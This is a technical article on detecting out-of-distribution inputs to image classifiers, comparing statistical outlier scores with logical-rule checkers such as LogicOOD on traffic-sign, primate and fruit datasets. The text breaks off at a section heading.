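# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with logical rules, and the cost of the knowledge bases they need

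## Out-of-distribution inputs and what a logical rule can add

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that do not resemble the data a machine-learning model learned from. Neural networks tend to be reliable only on familiar inputs, and on unfamiliar ones they often give wrong answers with high confidence. Most detectors look for unusual statistical patterns inside the network. A smaller body of research adds logical rules about the domain. People write down what must hold for ordinary inputs, and the system flags any input that seems to break a rule. Writing the rules and keeping them correct takes labour, which is worthwhile only if the rules catch enough OOD inputs.

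A classifier that sorts photographs of German traffic signs into 43 classes has no option for "none of these". If it is given a photograph of a stop sign that someone has painted blue, it will probably still classify it as a stop sign because of the octagon and the lettering, and it may do so with very high confidence. A person would notice immediately that something is wrong. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) use this example in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, and add that current detectors have no easy way to include the knowledge that stop signs are red.

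### Scores, thresholds and two measures

The formal definition starts from the process that produced the training data, in this case somebody photographing signs on German roads. This process gives each image x a probability density p(x). Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, define the OOD inputs as those with p(x) < α, for some small threshold α. The remaining inputs are in-distribution (ID). A stop sign half hidden by a branch is unusual, but the process does produce such pictures. A blue stop sign has a density at or near zero, because traffic regulations fix the colour.

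Nobody can compute p(x) for real photographs, so OOD detectors use an outlier score instead. A detector consists of a function D, which gives higher scores to more suspicious inputs, and a threshold τ. The system rejects x when D(x) ≥ τ.

Researchers grade such a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher outlier score than a random in-distribution (ID) input. An AUROC of 100% means perfect ordering, and 50% means guessing. Suppose five ordinary sign photographs get outlier scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, while four OOD images get 0.4 (the blue stop sign), 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The OOD image has the higher score in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of an OOD image and an ordinary one, so the AUROC is 85%.

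FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, so the threshold must be set to catch at least 95% of the OOD inputs. With only four OOD inputs, the detector has to catch all of them, which requires a threshold of 0.4. At that threshold, it also rejects two of the five ordinary photographs, those with scores of 0.5 and 0.7, so FPR95 is 40%.

Some papers computing FPR95 instead treat ID inputs as the positive class. They set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, then report the share of OOD inputs that also pass. On the same nine scores, all five ordinary photographs must now pass. The OOD images at 0.4 and 0.6 pass too, so FPR95 becomes 50%. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found both conventions in the literature, along with papers that never state which one they use. AUROC is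 the same under either convention, so it is safer to compare across papers.

But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated detectors that all reach 100% AUROC, some with a wide gap between ID and OOD scores and some with almost none, and a slightly misplaced threshold would ruin only those with almost no gap. The researchers also object that benchmarks usually set a new threshold for each OOD test set, whereas a deployed system needs one threshold for all its inputs.

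### The statistical detectors

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the standard baseline, takes the largest of these probabilities and reverses its sign:

D(x) = −max_y [ exp(f(x)_y) / Σ_i exp(f(x)_i) ]

Here f(x)_y is the logit for class y. The less sure the classifier is of its best guess, the higher the outlier score.

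The energy score skips the normalisation and uses D(x) = −log Σ_i exp(f(x)_i). In a three-class example, logits of (5, 0, 0) and (10, 5, 5) both give a top probability of about 98.7%, so MSP cannot separate them. Their energies are about −5 and −10, and the first input looks more suspicious because its energy is higher.

Mahalanobis distance uses the features, which are the numbers the network computes just before the logits. The method fits a Gaussian to the training features of each class. The outlier score of a new input is the distance from its features to the centre of the nearest Gaussian, with each direction scaled by how much the training features vary along it.

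ViM (virtual-logit matching) uses both features and logits. It measures how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data and converts that amount into a logit for an extra "virtual" class. The softmax probability of that class is the outlier score.

An ensemble trains several networks and averages their outputs, so disagreement between them lowers the average confidence. Kirchheim and colleagues use a variant in which the networks learn different targets, such as the class, colour and shape of a sign, and the detector averages their MSP scores. This variant is the fairest baseline for a rule-based detector because it uses the same networks without the rules.

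None of these detectors is best everywhere. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 models and attributed over 20% of the variance in performance to the interaction between model and detector, so a ranking on one network may not carry over to another. All the detectors still do badly on hard tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its OOD images from the validation set of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Among combinations of eight networks and 21 detectors, the best accepted 64.4% of the OOD images as ID at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

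### Whether these detectors answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores will not fix this. A detector built on logits measures whether the classifier is unsure which ID label to assign, and one built on features measures whether the input's features lie far from those of the training data. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and a classifier trained only to separate its own classes may lack the information to determine that.

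Their simplest demonstration uses a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, and dogs as the OOD inputs. The network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, so the dogs' features nearly coincide with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance reaches an AUROC of 53.7%. The same explanation plausibly applies to the blue stop sign. A classifier can separate stop signs from the other 42 classes by their octagonal shape alone, so nothing in its training pushes it to use the colour.

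Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images, to measure how much of the error no feature-based score could remove. It could not cleanly separate the harder sets. For the largest network they tried, pretrained on internet-scale data, the error from indistinguishable features was still over 5%. Irrelevant features caused much of the remaining gap. Keeping only the directions that best separate a given OOD set raised Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the directions that helped on one OOD set hurt on others, and in practice nobody knows the OOD set in advance.

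Logit-based scores can flag ID inputs as OOD and miss inputs that are OOD. Many ImageNet photographs are clearly ID but contain several objects, so a network's prediction is rightly uncertain. The AUROC for separating these photographs from OOD images was only about 60%. A network can also make a confident prediction on an OOD input, which *CORE* (2026) calls a blind spot of all logit-based scores. Li and colleagues argue that ensembles have this problem too, because more ID data reduces uncertainty about the network's parameters without reducing the number of possible OOD inputs.

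The criticism also applies to the density definition given earlier. The goal is to find the probability that x came from a different distribution, which by Bayes' rule depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x). Knowing p(x) does not determine the numerator. Suppose ID data follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD data one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that uses the exact ID density flags points far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is about 85.5%. A detector that ignores the density and flags the points furthest to the right has an AUROC of 92.1%.

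This criticism seems right about what such detectors can guarantee, but it is less clear that it rules out using them in practice. There does not seem to be a point-by-point rebuttal. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, mostly supports the criticism. One failure in that study, an AUROC of 32.6%, came from a faulty benchmark that labelled a class from the training data as OOD, and removing the class from training raised the figure to 91.1%. Across 19 clean settings, however, a method with access to OOD labels still beat every detector without them. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) is less critical. It cites theoretical work in which ID labels significantly improve detection, and examines which shifts a classifier can in principle detect, given its set of classes.

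Other papers propose a different task for detectors. Guérin et al. (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a runtime monitor should discard wrong predictions, whatever distribution the input came from. The position paper *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* recommends using detectors to catch subtle changes that lower the network's accuracy without altering the meaning of an image. In its case study on outlining polyps in medical images, using detectors this way cut the expected cost per patient by more than 40%.

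A rule can supply information that the classifier never had to learn. Training on example OOD inputs can too, though Li and colleagues found that adding an "unseen" class helps only when those examples resemble the OOD inputs met later. If stop signs are always red, then p(x) is zero for a blue one, and the ratio in Bayes' rule is unbounded for any source that produces blue stop signs, so there is no need to guess what that source looks like. However, a network still has to identify the colour, and that network is also a classifier trained on ID data, although unlike the sign classifier it has to learn about colour.

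### Just enough logic

The rules come from first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. A predicate is a property that is either true or false of an object: RED(x) is true when x is red. A function returns a value instead, so colour(x) might return "blue". Words such as "and" (∧) and "not" (¬) join simple statements into longer ones, and the symbol ∀, read "for all", makes a statement about every object at once. Kirchheim and Ortmeier write the rule for stop signs like this:

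∀x: class(x) = stop sign → colour(x) = red ∧ shape(x) = octagon

In words, the rule is that for every input, if its class is "stop sign", then its colour is red and its shape is an octagon. The arrow is an implication, which differs slightly from "if" in ordinary speech. It is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false.

| Class is "stop sign" | Colour is red and shape is octagon | The rule is |
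|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true |
| yes | no | false |
| no | yes | true |
| no | no | true |

The blue stop sign falls in the second row if the classifier labels it a stop sign. In the last two rows the class is something else, and the rule is true whatever the colour and shape, because it applies only to stop signs. A photograph of a sofa that the classifier labels "keep right" therefore passes the stop-sign rule, and so does the blue stop sign if it gets the same label. Catching the blue stop sign then takes a second rule, that keep-right signs are blue circles, which it breaks because it is an octagon.

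An input satisfies a rule when the rule is true of the properties the system reports for that input. A knowledge base consists of all the rules and the vocabulary they use, and an input satisfies it when the input satisfies every rule. A knowledge base for traffic signs needs at least one rule per class, because any input labelled with a class that has no rule would pass. The sign rules need only a small part of first-order logic, because each rule concerns the properties of a single input, not relations between inputs.

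### What the rules contribute

Most obviously, a logical rule can add knowledge that the network's statistics may not contain. The law sets the colour of a stop sign, so we know it without any photographs, and it holds whether or not the classifier's features preserve it. Kirchheim and colleagues argue that such knowledge cannot hurt detection. If a rule excludes only inputs of zero density, everything it rejects is OOD by definition, so adding its rejections to those of an existing detector can only raise the number of OOD inputs caught. This assumes that the rule is true and that the system reads colour and shape correctly. The second assumption often fails in practice, and their rules improved detection on traffic signs but made it worse on photographs of primates.

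A rule also gives a reason for each rejection it causes. An engineer can't tell from an outlier score of 0.93 what was wrong with the picture. In one of Kirchheim and colleagues' examples, the classifier labelled an OOD image "priority road" with 100% confidence, while the colour and shape networks reported a red square. Priority-road signs are yellow squares, so the system could name the rule that failed and the property that broke it. The engineer can use this explanation to start investigating, although it describes what the networks reported, which may differ from what the picture shows.

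People can also edit the rules, because each one is a line of text. Changing what a neural network has learned usually means retraining it, because nobody knows which of its parameters hold a given fact. A safety assessor can read the knowledge base and notice that a sign is missing, and if the authorities changed the colour of a sign, an engineer could correct its rule by replacing one word. The networks that predict class, colour and shape might still need new training pictures.

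## Turning an input into statements that a rule can check

To apply the stop-sign rule, a computer needs a truth value for "the colour is red", which an image file doesn't contain. Each sign photograph in Kirchheim and Ortmeier's experiments is a grid of 32 × 32 pixels with three brightness values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Nobody can write down which combinations of these numbers amount to a red sign. A red sign in deep shade may have less red light in its pixels than a blue sign in full sun, and a brick wall behind the sign adds more red pixels. Shape is even harder, because the octagon can be tilted, off-centre or half covered by a branch.

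A network has to learn what the words in the rules refer to. A concept detector is a model that predicts one human-readable property of an input, usually by choosing from a fixed list of values. For example, a colour detector computes one logit per colour, and the system keeps the colour with the highest logit. Running all the detectors on one image gives its predicted state, such as ⟨stop sign, blue, octagon⟩, and the rules apply to this list. The true state is the list of properties the input really has.

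The predicted state does not include each detector's confidence. A colour detector that scores red only slightly above orange outputs red, just as it would for a clearly red object. Like the sign classifier, each detector always outputs one of its classes, so even an image of a sofa is assigned a colour and a shape.

### Training the detectors

Kirchheim and Ortmeier train a separate network for each concept (class, colour and shape). All three are WideResNet-40s, a standard 40-layer image classifier. They start from weights pretrained on a shrunken version of ImageNet and train for ten more epochs on the same 35,000 sign photographs, with only the labels differing between networks.

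The dataset gives only the class of each sign. Annotating colour and shape by hand would mean adding 70,000 labels to the training images. But traffic law fixes the colour and shape of each class, so a table of 86 entries covers all 43 classes, and a short script can use it to label the images. Kirchheim and colleagues did something similar for primates with WordNet, a database that sorts nouns into kinds and sub-kinds. WordNet classifies every gibbon as a lesser ape and every lesser ape as an ape, so an image labelled "gibbon" can also be labelled "lesser ape" and "ape" automatically.

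This works only if the class determines the property. In CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 face photographs, no other label determines whether someone has grey hair or wears lipstick. Each photograph is therefore annotated separately for 40 yes-or-no attributes, which makes about eight million labels in all. Kirchheim and Ortmeier cite earlier work that found significant errors in these labels.

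Training a detector also requires counterexamples. Kirchheim and colleagues could train detectors for "ape" and "monkey" on their primate photographs, but not one for "primate", because every training image showed a primate. To train that detector, they had to add photographs from ten other ImageNet classes as auxiliary outliers, which are example OOD inputs used in training.

Derived labels also carry a risk that hand-made ones can avoid. Each class of sign in the training data has a fixed colour, so a colour detector could get every label right by recognising the sign and outputting its usual colour. It would then output "red" for a blue stop sign, and the image would pass the check. A trained network may well rely on colour itself, which is probably an easier cue than the identity of 43 signs. But the labels don't guarantee this, so a few photographs of repainted signs with hand-made colour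 labels would be a sensible precaution.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose there are N detectors, detector i is right with probability a_i, and their errors are independent. The whole predicted state is correct only if every detector is right:

P(predicted state = true state) = a_1 × a_2 × … × a_N

If detector errors are independent, three detectors that are each 99% accurate will all be correct 0.99³, or about 97%, of the time. With eight detectors that are each 97% accurate, this falls to 0.97⁸, or about 78%, so more than a fifth of the states contain at least one mistake.

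The share of correct states depends on how the detectors' errors overlap. If the eight detectors always failed on the same images, 97% of states would be correct, and if no two ever failed together, 76% would be. Kirchheim and colleagues prove that adding a detector can never raise the probability of a correct state, however the errors overlap, because the longer list is correct only if the shorter one was. In their primate experiment, the class detector was wrong on 18.6% of the ID images, so at most 81.4% of the states for ID images could be fully correct, however accurate the other seven detectors were.

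A wrong state causes a false alarm only if it is invalid, meaning it breaks a rule. The traffic-sign rules give each class exactly one colour and one shape, so a mistake by the colour detector or the shape detector alone always makes the state invalid. A mistake by the class detector can leave the state valid. If the detector confuses two speed limits, which have the same colour and shape, the system accepts the image with the wrong class.

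Among the ID primate images that the rules rejected, 46.8% were misclassified, compared with 18.6% overall. The other 53.2% were classified correctly. A correct state never breaks the primate hierarchy, so at least one of the seven yes-or-no detectors must have been wrong about each of those images. The additional detectors therefore caused a little over half of the false alarms by themselves.

Some false alarms are useful. In one example from Kirchheim and colleagues, the class detector labelled a partly hidden sign "keep right" with 96% confidence, while the other two detectors correctly reported a yellow square. The rules rejected the image. AUROC counts this as an error because the photograph was in-distribution, but the rejection would keep a car from acting on the wrong label.

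### Why the detectors should fail independently

A rule can expose a mistake only when two detectors disagree. If the class and colour detectors use the same internal features, whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the other in a matching way, producing a wrong state that satisfies every rule. Kirchheim and colleagues therefore used a separate network for each concept, rather than one large network (the backbone) that computes shared features and a small output layer for each concept. Separate networks take more memory and computation, but they can run in parallel, so the response need not be slower.

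Networks with separate weights can still make correlated errors. The three traffic-sign networks share the same architecture, pretraining and photographs, and motion blur affects all of them at once. The product formula is therefore only a rough guide.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested the shared design on traffic signs. They compared strict logic, which rejects any image that breaks a rule, with a Markov logic network (MLN), which gives each rule a learned weight. They also combined both with the ensemble score of the three detectors.

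| Method | AUROC, separate networks | AUROC, shared backbone | FPR95, shared backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict logic alone | 86.2% | 47.7% | 100% |
| MLN alone | 86.2% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Ensemble, no rules | 99.8% | 99.1% | 3.3% |
| Strict logic + ensemble | 99.9% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| MLN + ensemble | 99.9% | 98.9% | 3.7% |

Strict logic alone drops to about chance, while the MLN with the ensemble loses only one point. But on the shared backbone, the rules no longer help, and even that combination does slightly worse than the ensemble without rules.

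Kirchheim and Ortmeier had predicted a decline because of correlated errors, but their results suggest that something else also went wrong. An image that breaks a strict rule gets the highest possible outlier score, so it is rejected at every threshold. Strict logic with the ensemble had an FPR95 of 60.0%, of which the ensemble alone accounts for at most 3.3 points. The rules must therefore have rejected roughly 57% to 60% of ordinary sign photographs, compared with under 0.5% when the networks were separate.

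Correlated errors would have the opposite effect on ordinary photographs, since matching mistakes produce valid states. For a check with only two outcomes, AUROC is ½ × (1 + share of OOD inputs rejected − share of ID inputs rejected), if ties count as half. By this formula, about three quarters of the lost AUROC comes from false alarms and a quarter from missed OOD inputs. Most likely, at least one of the detectors on the shared backbone was simply inaccurate. The ablation is good evidence that strict rules are fragile when the detectors are poor, but much weaker evidence about independence. A fairer test would compare shared and separate detectors of equal accuracy.

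### When concepts satisfy the rules but mean something else

Every detector described so far had labels for its own concept. Such labels are often unavailable, so researchers train the concept network through the rules instead. The network predicts concepts, the rules turn them into a final answer, and training compares only that answer with a label. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews what can go wrong. Symbol grounding is the problem of connecting a symbol such as "red light" to the things in the world that it names. A network takes a reasoning shortcut when it grounds concepts incorrectly but the rules still turn them into the right final answers.

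The main example is a car that must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data are dashboard images labelled "stop" or "go". A network that classifies every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian still makes the correct decision every time.

The rule allows 26 such misreadings. Two yes-or-no concepts have four combinations. "Neither" must be read as "neither", because it is the only combination that lets the car go. Each of the other three can be read as any of the three, because they all mean "stop". That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings with perfect driving decisions, only one of which is intended. More images of the same kind won't help, since all 27 give the right decision on every possible image. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) shows formally that better training or more examples can in principle remove concepts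 that give worse predictions, but not reasoning shortcuts, which are optimal solutions of the training problem.

The mistake shows up when the rules change. Suppose engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency. When a pedestrian is on the road, the network outputs "red light", so the ambulance drives on.

Rules of the form "if P then Q" allow an even simpler shortcut. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy such a rule by always reporting that P is false, without learning anything about Q. For example, a network can satisfy the stop-sign rule by never reporting a stop sign. The risk is greatest when the rules provide most of the training signal and labels are scarce.

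A valid state is therefore weak evidence that the detectors read the image correctly. The traffic-sign detectors are less exposed to this problem than the driving network, because each had its own labels. With derived labels, however, a colour detector could still give the right colour for every ordinary sign without using colour.

### Remedies for reasoning shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, but this is expensive, and in the worst case people would have to label every combination of them. A method based on prototypes needs only a few labelled examples of each concept. It assigns a new input to the concept whose examples have the most similar features. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that one labelled example per concept raised the F1 score for concepts (a measure that combines precision and recall) from 4% to 96% on a digit-arithmetic task and from 25%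 to 94% on a visual logic task. Both tasks are artificial benchmarks, however, and according to Marconato and colleagues, neither prototypes nor full concept labels removed all shortcuts on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes.

Another option is to add rules. Suppose a network reports "red light" whenever it sees a pedestrian. If we add the rule that a traffic light can't be red and green at once, the network will break it whenever a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light, provided the training data contain such scenes. But somebody has to find the right rule, and in some domains there is none to add. For example, if the task is to add two digits, the rules of arithmetic are already complete. Training on a second task can help in such cases. In a small example with the digits 2 to 5, asking for the product as well as the sum leaves only the correct reading of the digits, but asking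 which digit is larger does not.

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) present a method for finding missing rules. It checks whether a set of rules allows exactly one meaning for the concepts and, if not, adds constraints one at a time until it does. This takes at most as many rounds as there are alternative meanings. They prove that the check is coNP-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast on every rule set, and that finding the smallest set of constraints to add is NP-hard. They tested the method on eight benchmark domains.

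If shortcuts remain, the system can at least flag the concepts they affect. A method called bears trains several concept networks, usually five to ten, and encourages them to interpret the concepts differently while still fitting the rules. The networks will agree about green lights, because the rules allow only one interpretation of them, but disagree about pedestrians and red lights, so their averaged prediction is uncertain about the ambiguous concepts. Marconato and colleagues report that ordinary networks trained through rules tend to be very confident even about badly grounded concepts. Annotators can also use the uncertainty from bears to decide which concepts to label first.

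### Concepts from an autoencoder

Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran instead obtain checkable concepts from a variational autoencoder in *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder* (2022). The autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from the list. Normally a single factor such as rain affects many of these numbers. "Disentangling" them means giving each factor its own part of the list, so that an unusual value there shows which factor is responsible.

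Rahiminasab and colleagues first group the training images by factors that people can observe. They then train the autoencoder under logical rules that describe what a disentangled list should look like, and at run time they use the separated numbers to identify why an input is OOD. The training images need group labels rather than full descriptions. They tested the method on scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, and aimed only for partial disentanglement because labels this weak can't fully separate the factors in complex scenes.

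The rules are added to training through a logic tensor network, which replaces "true" and "false" with degrees of truth between 0 and 1 so that a network can learn from the rules. Marconato and colleagues describe reasoning shortcuts in architectures that include logic tensor networks. The part of the list reserved for rain could therefore satisfy the rules while responding to something that usually accompanies rain, such as a dark sky. Only test images in which one appears without the other would reveal this.

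## Rejecting inputs that break a strict rule

The most direct use of a predicted state is to reject every input whose state breaks a rule. Kirchheim and colleagues built a detector called LogicOOD that does this. Its perception system consists of the concept detectors, and its reasoning system, written in the logic-programming language Prolog, checks the predicted state against the knowledge base. Kirchheim and Ortmeier later extended LogicOOD in their work on weighted rules.

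### Why rejecting impossible inputs should help

The claim that true rules cannot hurt detection comes from a short argument about sets. Let X_O be the set of all OOD inputs, X_R the set that an existing detector rejects, and X_P a set of inputs with zero density, such as all blue stop signs. X_P lies inside X_O, so if the system rejects X_P in addition to X_R, then

|X_O ∩ (X_R ∪ X_P)| ≥ |X_O ∩ X_R|

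The combined detector catches at least as many OOD inputs as before. It also raises no new false alarms, because anything it newly rejects lies in X_P. At worst, the existing detector already caught everything in X_P, and the rules change nothing.

The argument assumes that the rules are true and the detectors are correct, and either assumption can fail. If even a few stop signs on the roads in question have faded to pink, the rule that stop signs are red puts ordinary inputs into X_P. The system also bases its rejections on the predicted state, so it can reject an ordinary photograph because a detector misread a property. The argument therefore proves only that true rules cannot worsen a system with perfect perception. In a real system, the rules help only if the extra OOD inputs they catch outweigh the extra false alarms, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

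### Three knowledge bases

For traffic signs, the system has detectors for class, colour and shape. There are 43 classes and 40 combinations of colour and shape, which gives 43 × 40 = 1,720 possible states. Each class has a rule that allows exactly one of the 40 combinations, so only 43 states are valid.

For primates, Kirchheim and colleagues also turned the WordNet links that had supplied the labels into rules, such as "every gibbon is a lesser ape" and "every lesser ape is an ape". They added rules that groups at the same level exclude each other, such as "no ape is a monkey". Together these rules imply that a gibbon is not a monkey, although no single rule implies this on its own. One detector chooses among 16 classes of primate, and seven yes-or-no detectors cover the larger groups. Their outputs can combine in 16 × 2⁷ = 2,048 ways, of which 16 satisfy the rules.

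Some of the primate rules are needed only because of how the detectors are set up. The researchers mention an alternative, a single network that outputs exactly one of "ape", "monkey" and "lemur". It could never label an input as both an ape and a monkey, so the rule against that combination would be unnecessary.

The fruit knowledge base is the simplest. One detector predicts which of 33 types of fruit an image shows, another predicts the colour, and the rules check that the two match, so a banana has to be yellow. This rule is less reliable than a traffic regulation because unripe bananas are green. It holds only if the in-distribution photographs show ripe bananas.

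### The outlier score

The simplest version of the method gives an input an outlier score of 0 if its state is valid and τ, the rejection threshold, if it is not. This version, called "Logic" in the results, misses every OOD input that happens to have a valid state. LogicOOD therefore falls back on ordinary outlier scores when the rules find nothing wrong:

D(x) = Σ_i λ_i D_i(x), if the predicted state is valid

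D(x) = τ, if the predicted state is invalid

Here D_i is the outlier score of concept detector i, and λ_i is that score's weight in the sum. Kirchheim and colleagues use MSP for each D_i. Suppose the three traffic-sign detectors predict a valid state with top probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60. With equal weights of one third, the outlier score is −0.83. Three probabilities of 0.99 would give a lower, less suspicious score of −0.99. An input with an invalid state ranks as more suspicious than every input with a valid state, regardless of the probabilities.

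If the knowledge base contains no rules, every state is valid and the score is just the weighted sum. With equal weights, this is the ensemble baseline, so any difference between LogicOOD and the ensemble in the experiments comes from the rules. With a weight of 1 for one detector and 0 for the others, it is that detector's ordinary score, which is why the researchers describe LogicOOD as a generalisation of existing detectors.

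### Checking states and adding rules

First-order logic is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every question posed in it. The rules here are much easier to check because they use Horn clauses, each of which has a list of conditions and at most one positive conclusion. Some rules are already Horn clauses, and the others can be split into them. The stop-sign rule, for instance, splits into one rule about colour and one about shape. Checking whether a state violates a set of Horn clauses takes polynomial time.

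When the state space is as small as 1,720 states, a programmer could also list the valid states in advance and have the system look up each predicted state in that list. Kirchheim and colleagues prove that listing the valid states is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The 40 yes-or-no attributes of the CelebA faces would give 2⁴⁰ possible states, or about 1.1 trillion.

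They also prove that adding a rule never enlarges the set of valid states, so it cannot make the system accept an input that the rules already rejected. Adding detectors makes a fully correct state less likely, so a growing system tends to reject more ordinary inputs. The researchers conclude that such a system becomes less usable but not less safe.

That conclusion is a little too optimistic, because the proof covers only rejections by the rules. A new detector also contributes to the weighted sum, and if it is very confident about an OOD input, it can pull that input's score below the threshold, so the system accepts it. Rejecting an input can also be unsafe. If the colour detector misreads a real stop sign and the car ignores the sign as a result, the car is less safe than one with no rules.

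### Results on signs, primates and fruit

Kirchheim and colleagues ran every experiment with ten random seeds and averaged the results over the seeds and the OOD test sets. The traffic-sign experiment used five OOD sets: a collection of textures, and a cropped and a resized version of each of two photograph collections, LSUN (scenes) and TinyImageNet (mostly objects and animals). The primate experiment used 800 ordinary test photographs and seven OOD sets, including photographs of other species and images made to fool neural networks. The fruit experiment otherwise followed the traffic-sign setup.

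| Method | AUROC, signs | AUROC, primates | AUROC, fruit | FPR95, signs | FPR95, primates | FPR95, fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 99.04% | 94.95% | 96.40% | 2.54% | 22.13% | 18.35% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.70% | 98.18% | 99.86% | 1.11% | 7.69% | 0.36% |
| ViM | 96.96% | 99.59% | 99.94% | 6.08% | 1.74% | 0.06% |
| Ensemble, no rules | 99.77% | 95.89% | 98.19% | 0.99% | 14.12% | 8.58% |
| Logic (rules only) | 86.08% | 73.90% | 74.55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
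| LogicOOD | 99.85% | 92.19% | 98.51% | 0.60% | 15.46% | 7.33% |

On traffic signs, LogicOOD beat every other method in the table, and its lead over the ensemble was statistically significant. The lead was only 0.08 points of AUROC, but the ensemble's AUROC was already almost perfect. Measured by FPR95, the rules cut false alarms on the 12,630 ordinary test signs from about 125 to about 76. Most of the AUROC improvement over a single MSP detector came from using three detectors instead of one, which added 0.73 points.

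Kirchheim and Ortmeier repeated the traffic-sign experiment with eight OOD sets, and LogicOOD again led the ensemble only slightly. ViM did much better in the rerun, at 99.47%, so its poor result in the first experiment is probably weak evidence against it. Neither experiment tested the blue stop sign. All the OOD images were unrelated pictures or random noise, and none of the test sets was designed to contain signs with the wrong colour or shape. Altered signs are the best reason for using the rules, but these figures do not measure how often the rules would catch them.

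Results on the other two datasets were less favourable. On fruit, LogicOOD was 0.32 points ahead of the ensemble, but that is no larger than the standard error of the ensemble's result, and both feature-based detectors were well ahead of LogicOOD. The researchers suggest using one of them for the fallback score instead of MSP. On primates, the rules lowered AUROC from 95.89% to 92.19%. Temperature scaling, which adjusts the detectors' probabilities to match their accuracy, did not help on any of the three datasets, because it changes a detector's confidence but not the value it reports, so the predicted states stay the same.

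### What the rules catch on their own

The "Logic" figures look poor beside the others, but AUROC means something different for a detector with only two outcomes. Let t be the share of OOD inputs that the rules reject, and f the share of ID inputs that they reject. Draw one OOD input and one ID input at random. There are four possibilities:

| OOD input | ID input | Probability | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
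| rejected | accepted | t(1 − f) | 1 |
| rejected | rejected | tf | ½ (tie) |
| accepted | accepted | (1 − t)(1 − f) | ½ (tie) |
| accepted | rejected | (1 − t)f | 0 |

Multiplying each probability by its value and adding up gives

AUROC = t(1 − f) + ½tf + ½(1 − t)(1 − f) = ½(1 + t − f)

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derives the same result in medical-testing terms, as the average of sensitivity and specificity. Most statistical software counts each tie as half, but if ties count as zero, the AUROC is t(1 − f), which can be far lower. For the traffic-sign rules, it would be about 72% instead of 86%. Muschelli considers AUROC potentially misleading for yes-or-no predictors, and comparing the rules' 86.08% with the ensemble's 99.77% can easily mislead a reader.

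Rearranging the formula gives t − f = 2 × AUROC − 1. The rules therefore rejected 72.2 percentage points more of the OOD images than of the ordinary ones on signs, 47.8 points more on primates and 49.1 points more on fruit. We can bound f using a version of LogicOOD with one more detector and rule. Since an added rule never reverses a rejection, that version rejects every image that the original rules reject. Its FPR95 is 0.13% on signs, 0.17% on fruit and 10.89% on primates, so f cannot be higher than these values. The original rules therefore caught about 72% of the OOD images on signs, with hardly any false alarms, about 49% on fruit, and between 48% and 59% on primates.

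The rules caught 72% of the unrelated pictures using only three words per image. If the detectors had reported a random colour and shape for each picture, only one in 40 would have matched its class by luck, and the rules would have caught 97.5%. About 28% passed instead, probably because the detectors all respond to the same visible features. A picture with a large blue disc, for example, tends to be classed as a blue round sign and also labelled "blue" and "circle", so it breaks no rule.

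The two-outcome structure also explains the FPR95 of 100%. The only useful settings are to reject the inputs that break a rule or to reject everything. The first catches 72% of the OOD images on signs, short of the required 95%, so FPR95 is measured at the second, where every ordinary image is a false alarm. The library behind these experiments uses the first setting that reaches 95% and does not interpolate between settings, as pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* shows.

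Kirchheim and Ortmeier report 93.76% for the same rules, averaged over 80 results from ten seeds and eight OOD sets. If the rules caught at least 95% of the OOD images in five of these results and fell short in the other 75, the average would be 93.75% plus a tiny contribution from the five. The difference between 100% and 93.76% therefore probably comes from a few runs on an easy test set, not from an improvement in the rules.

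### Why the primate rules did harm

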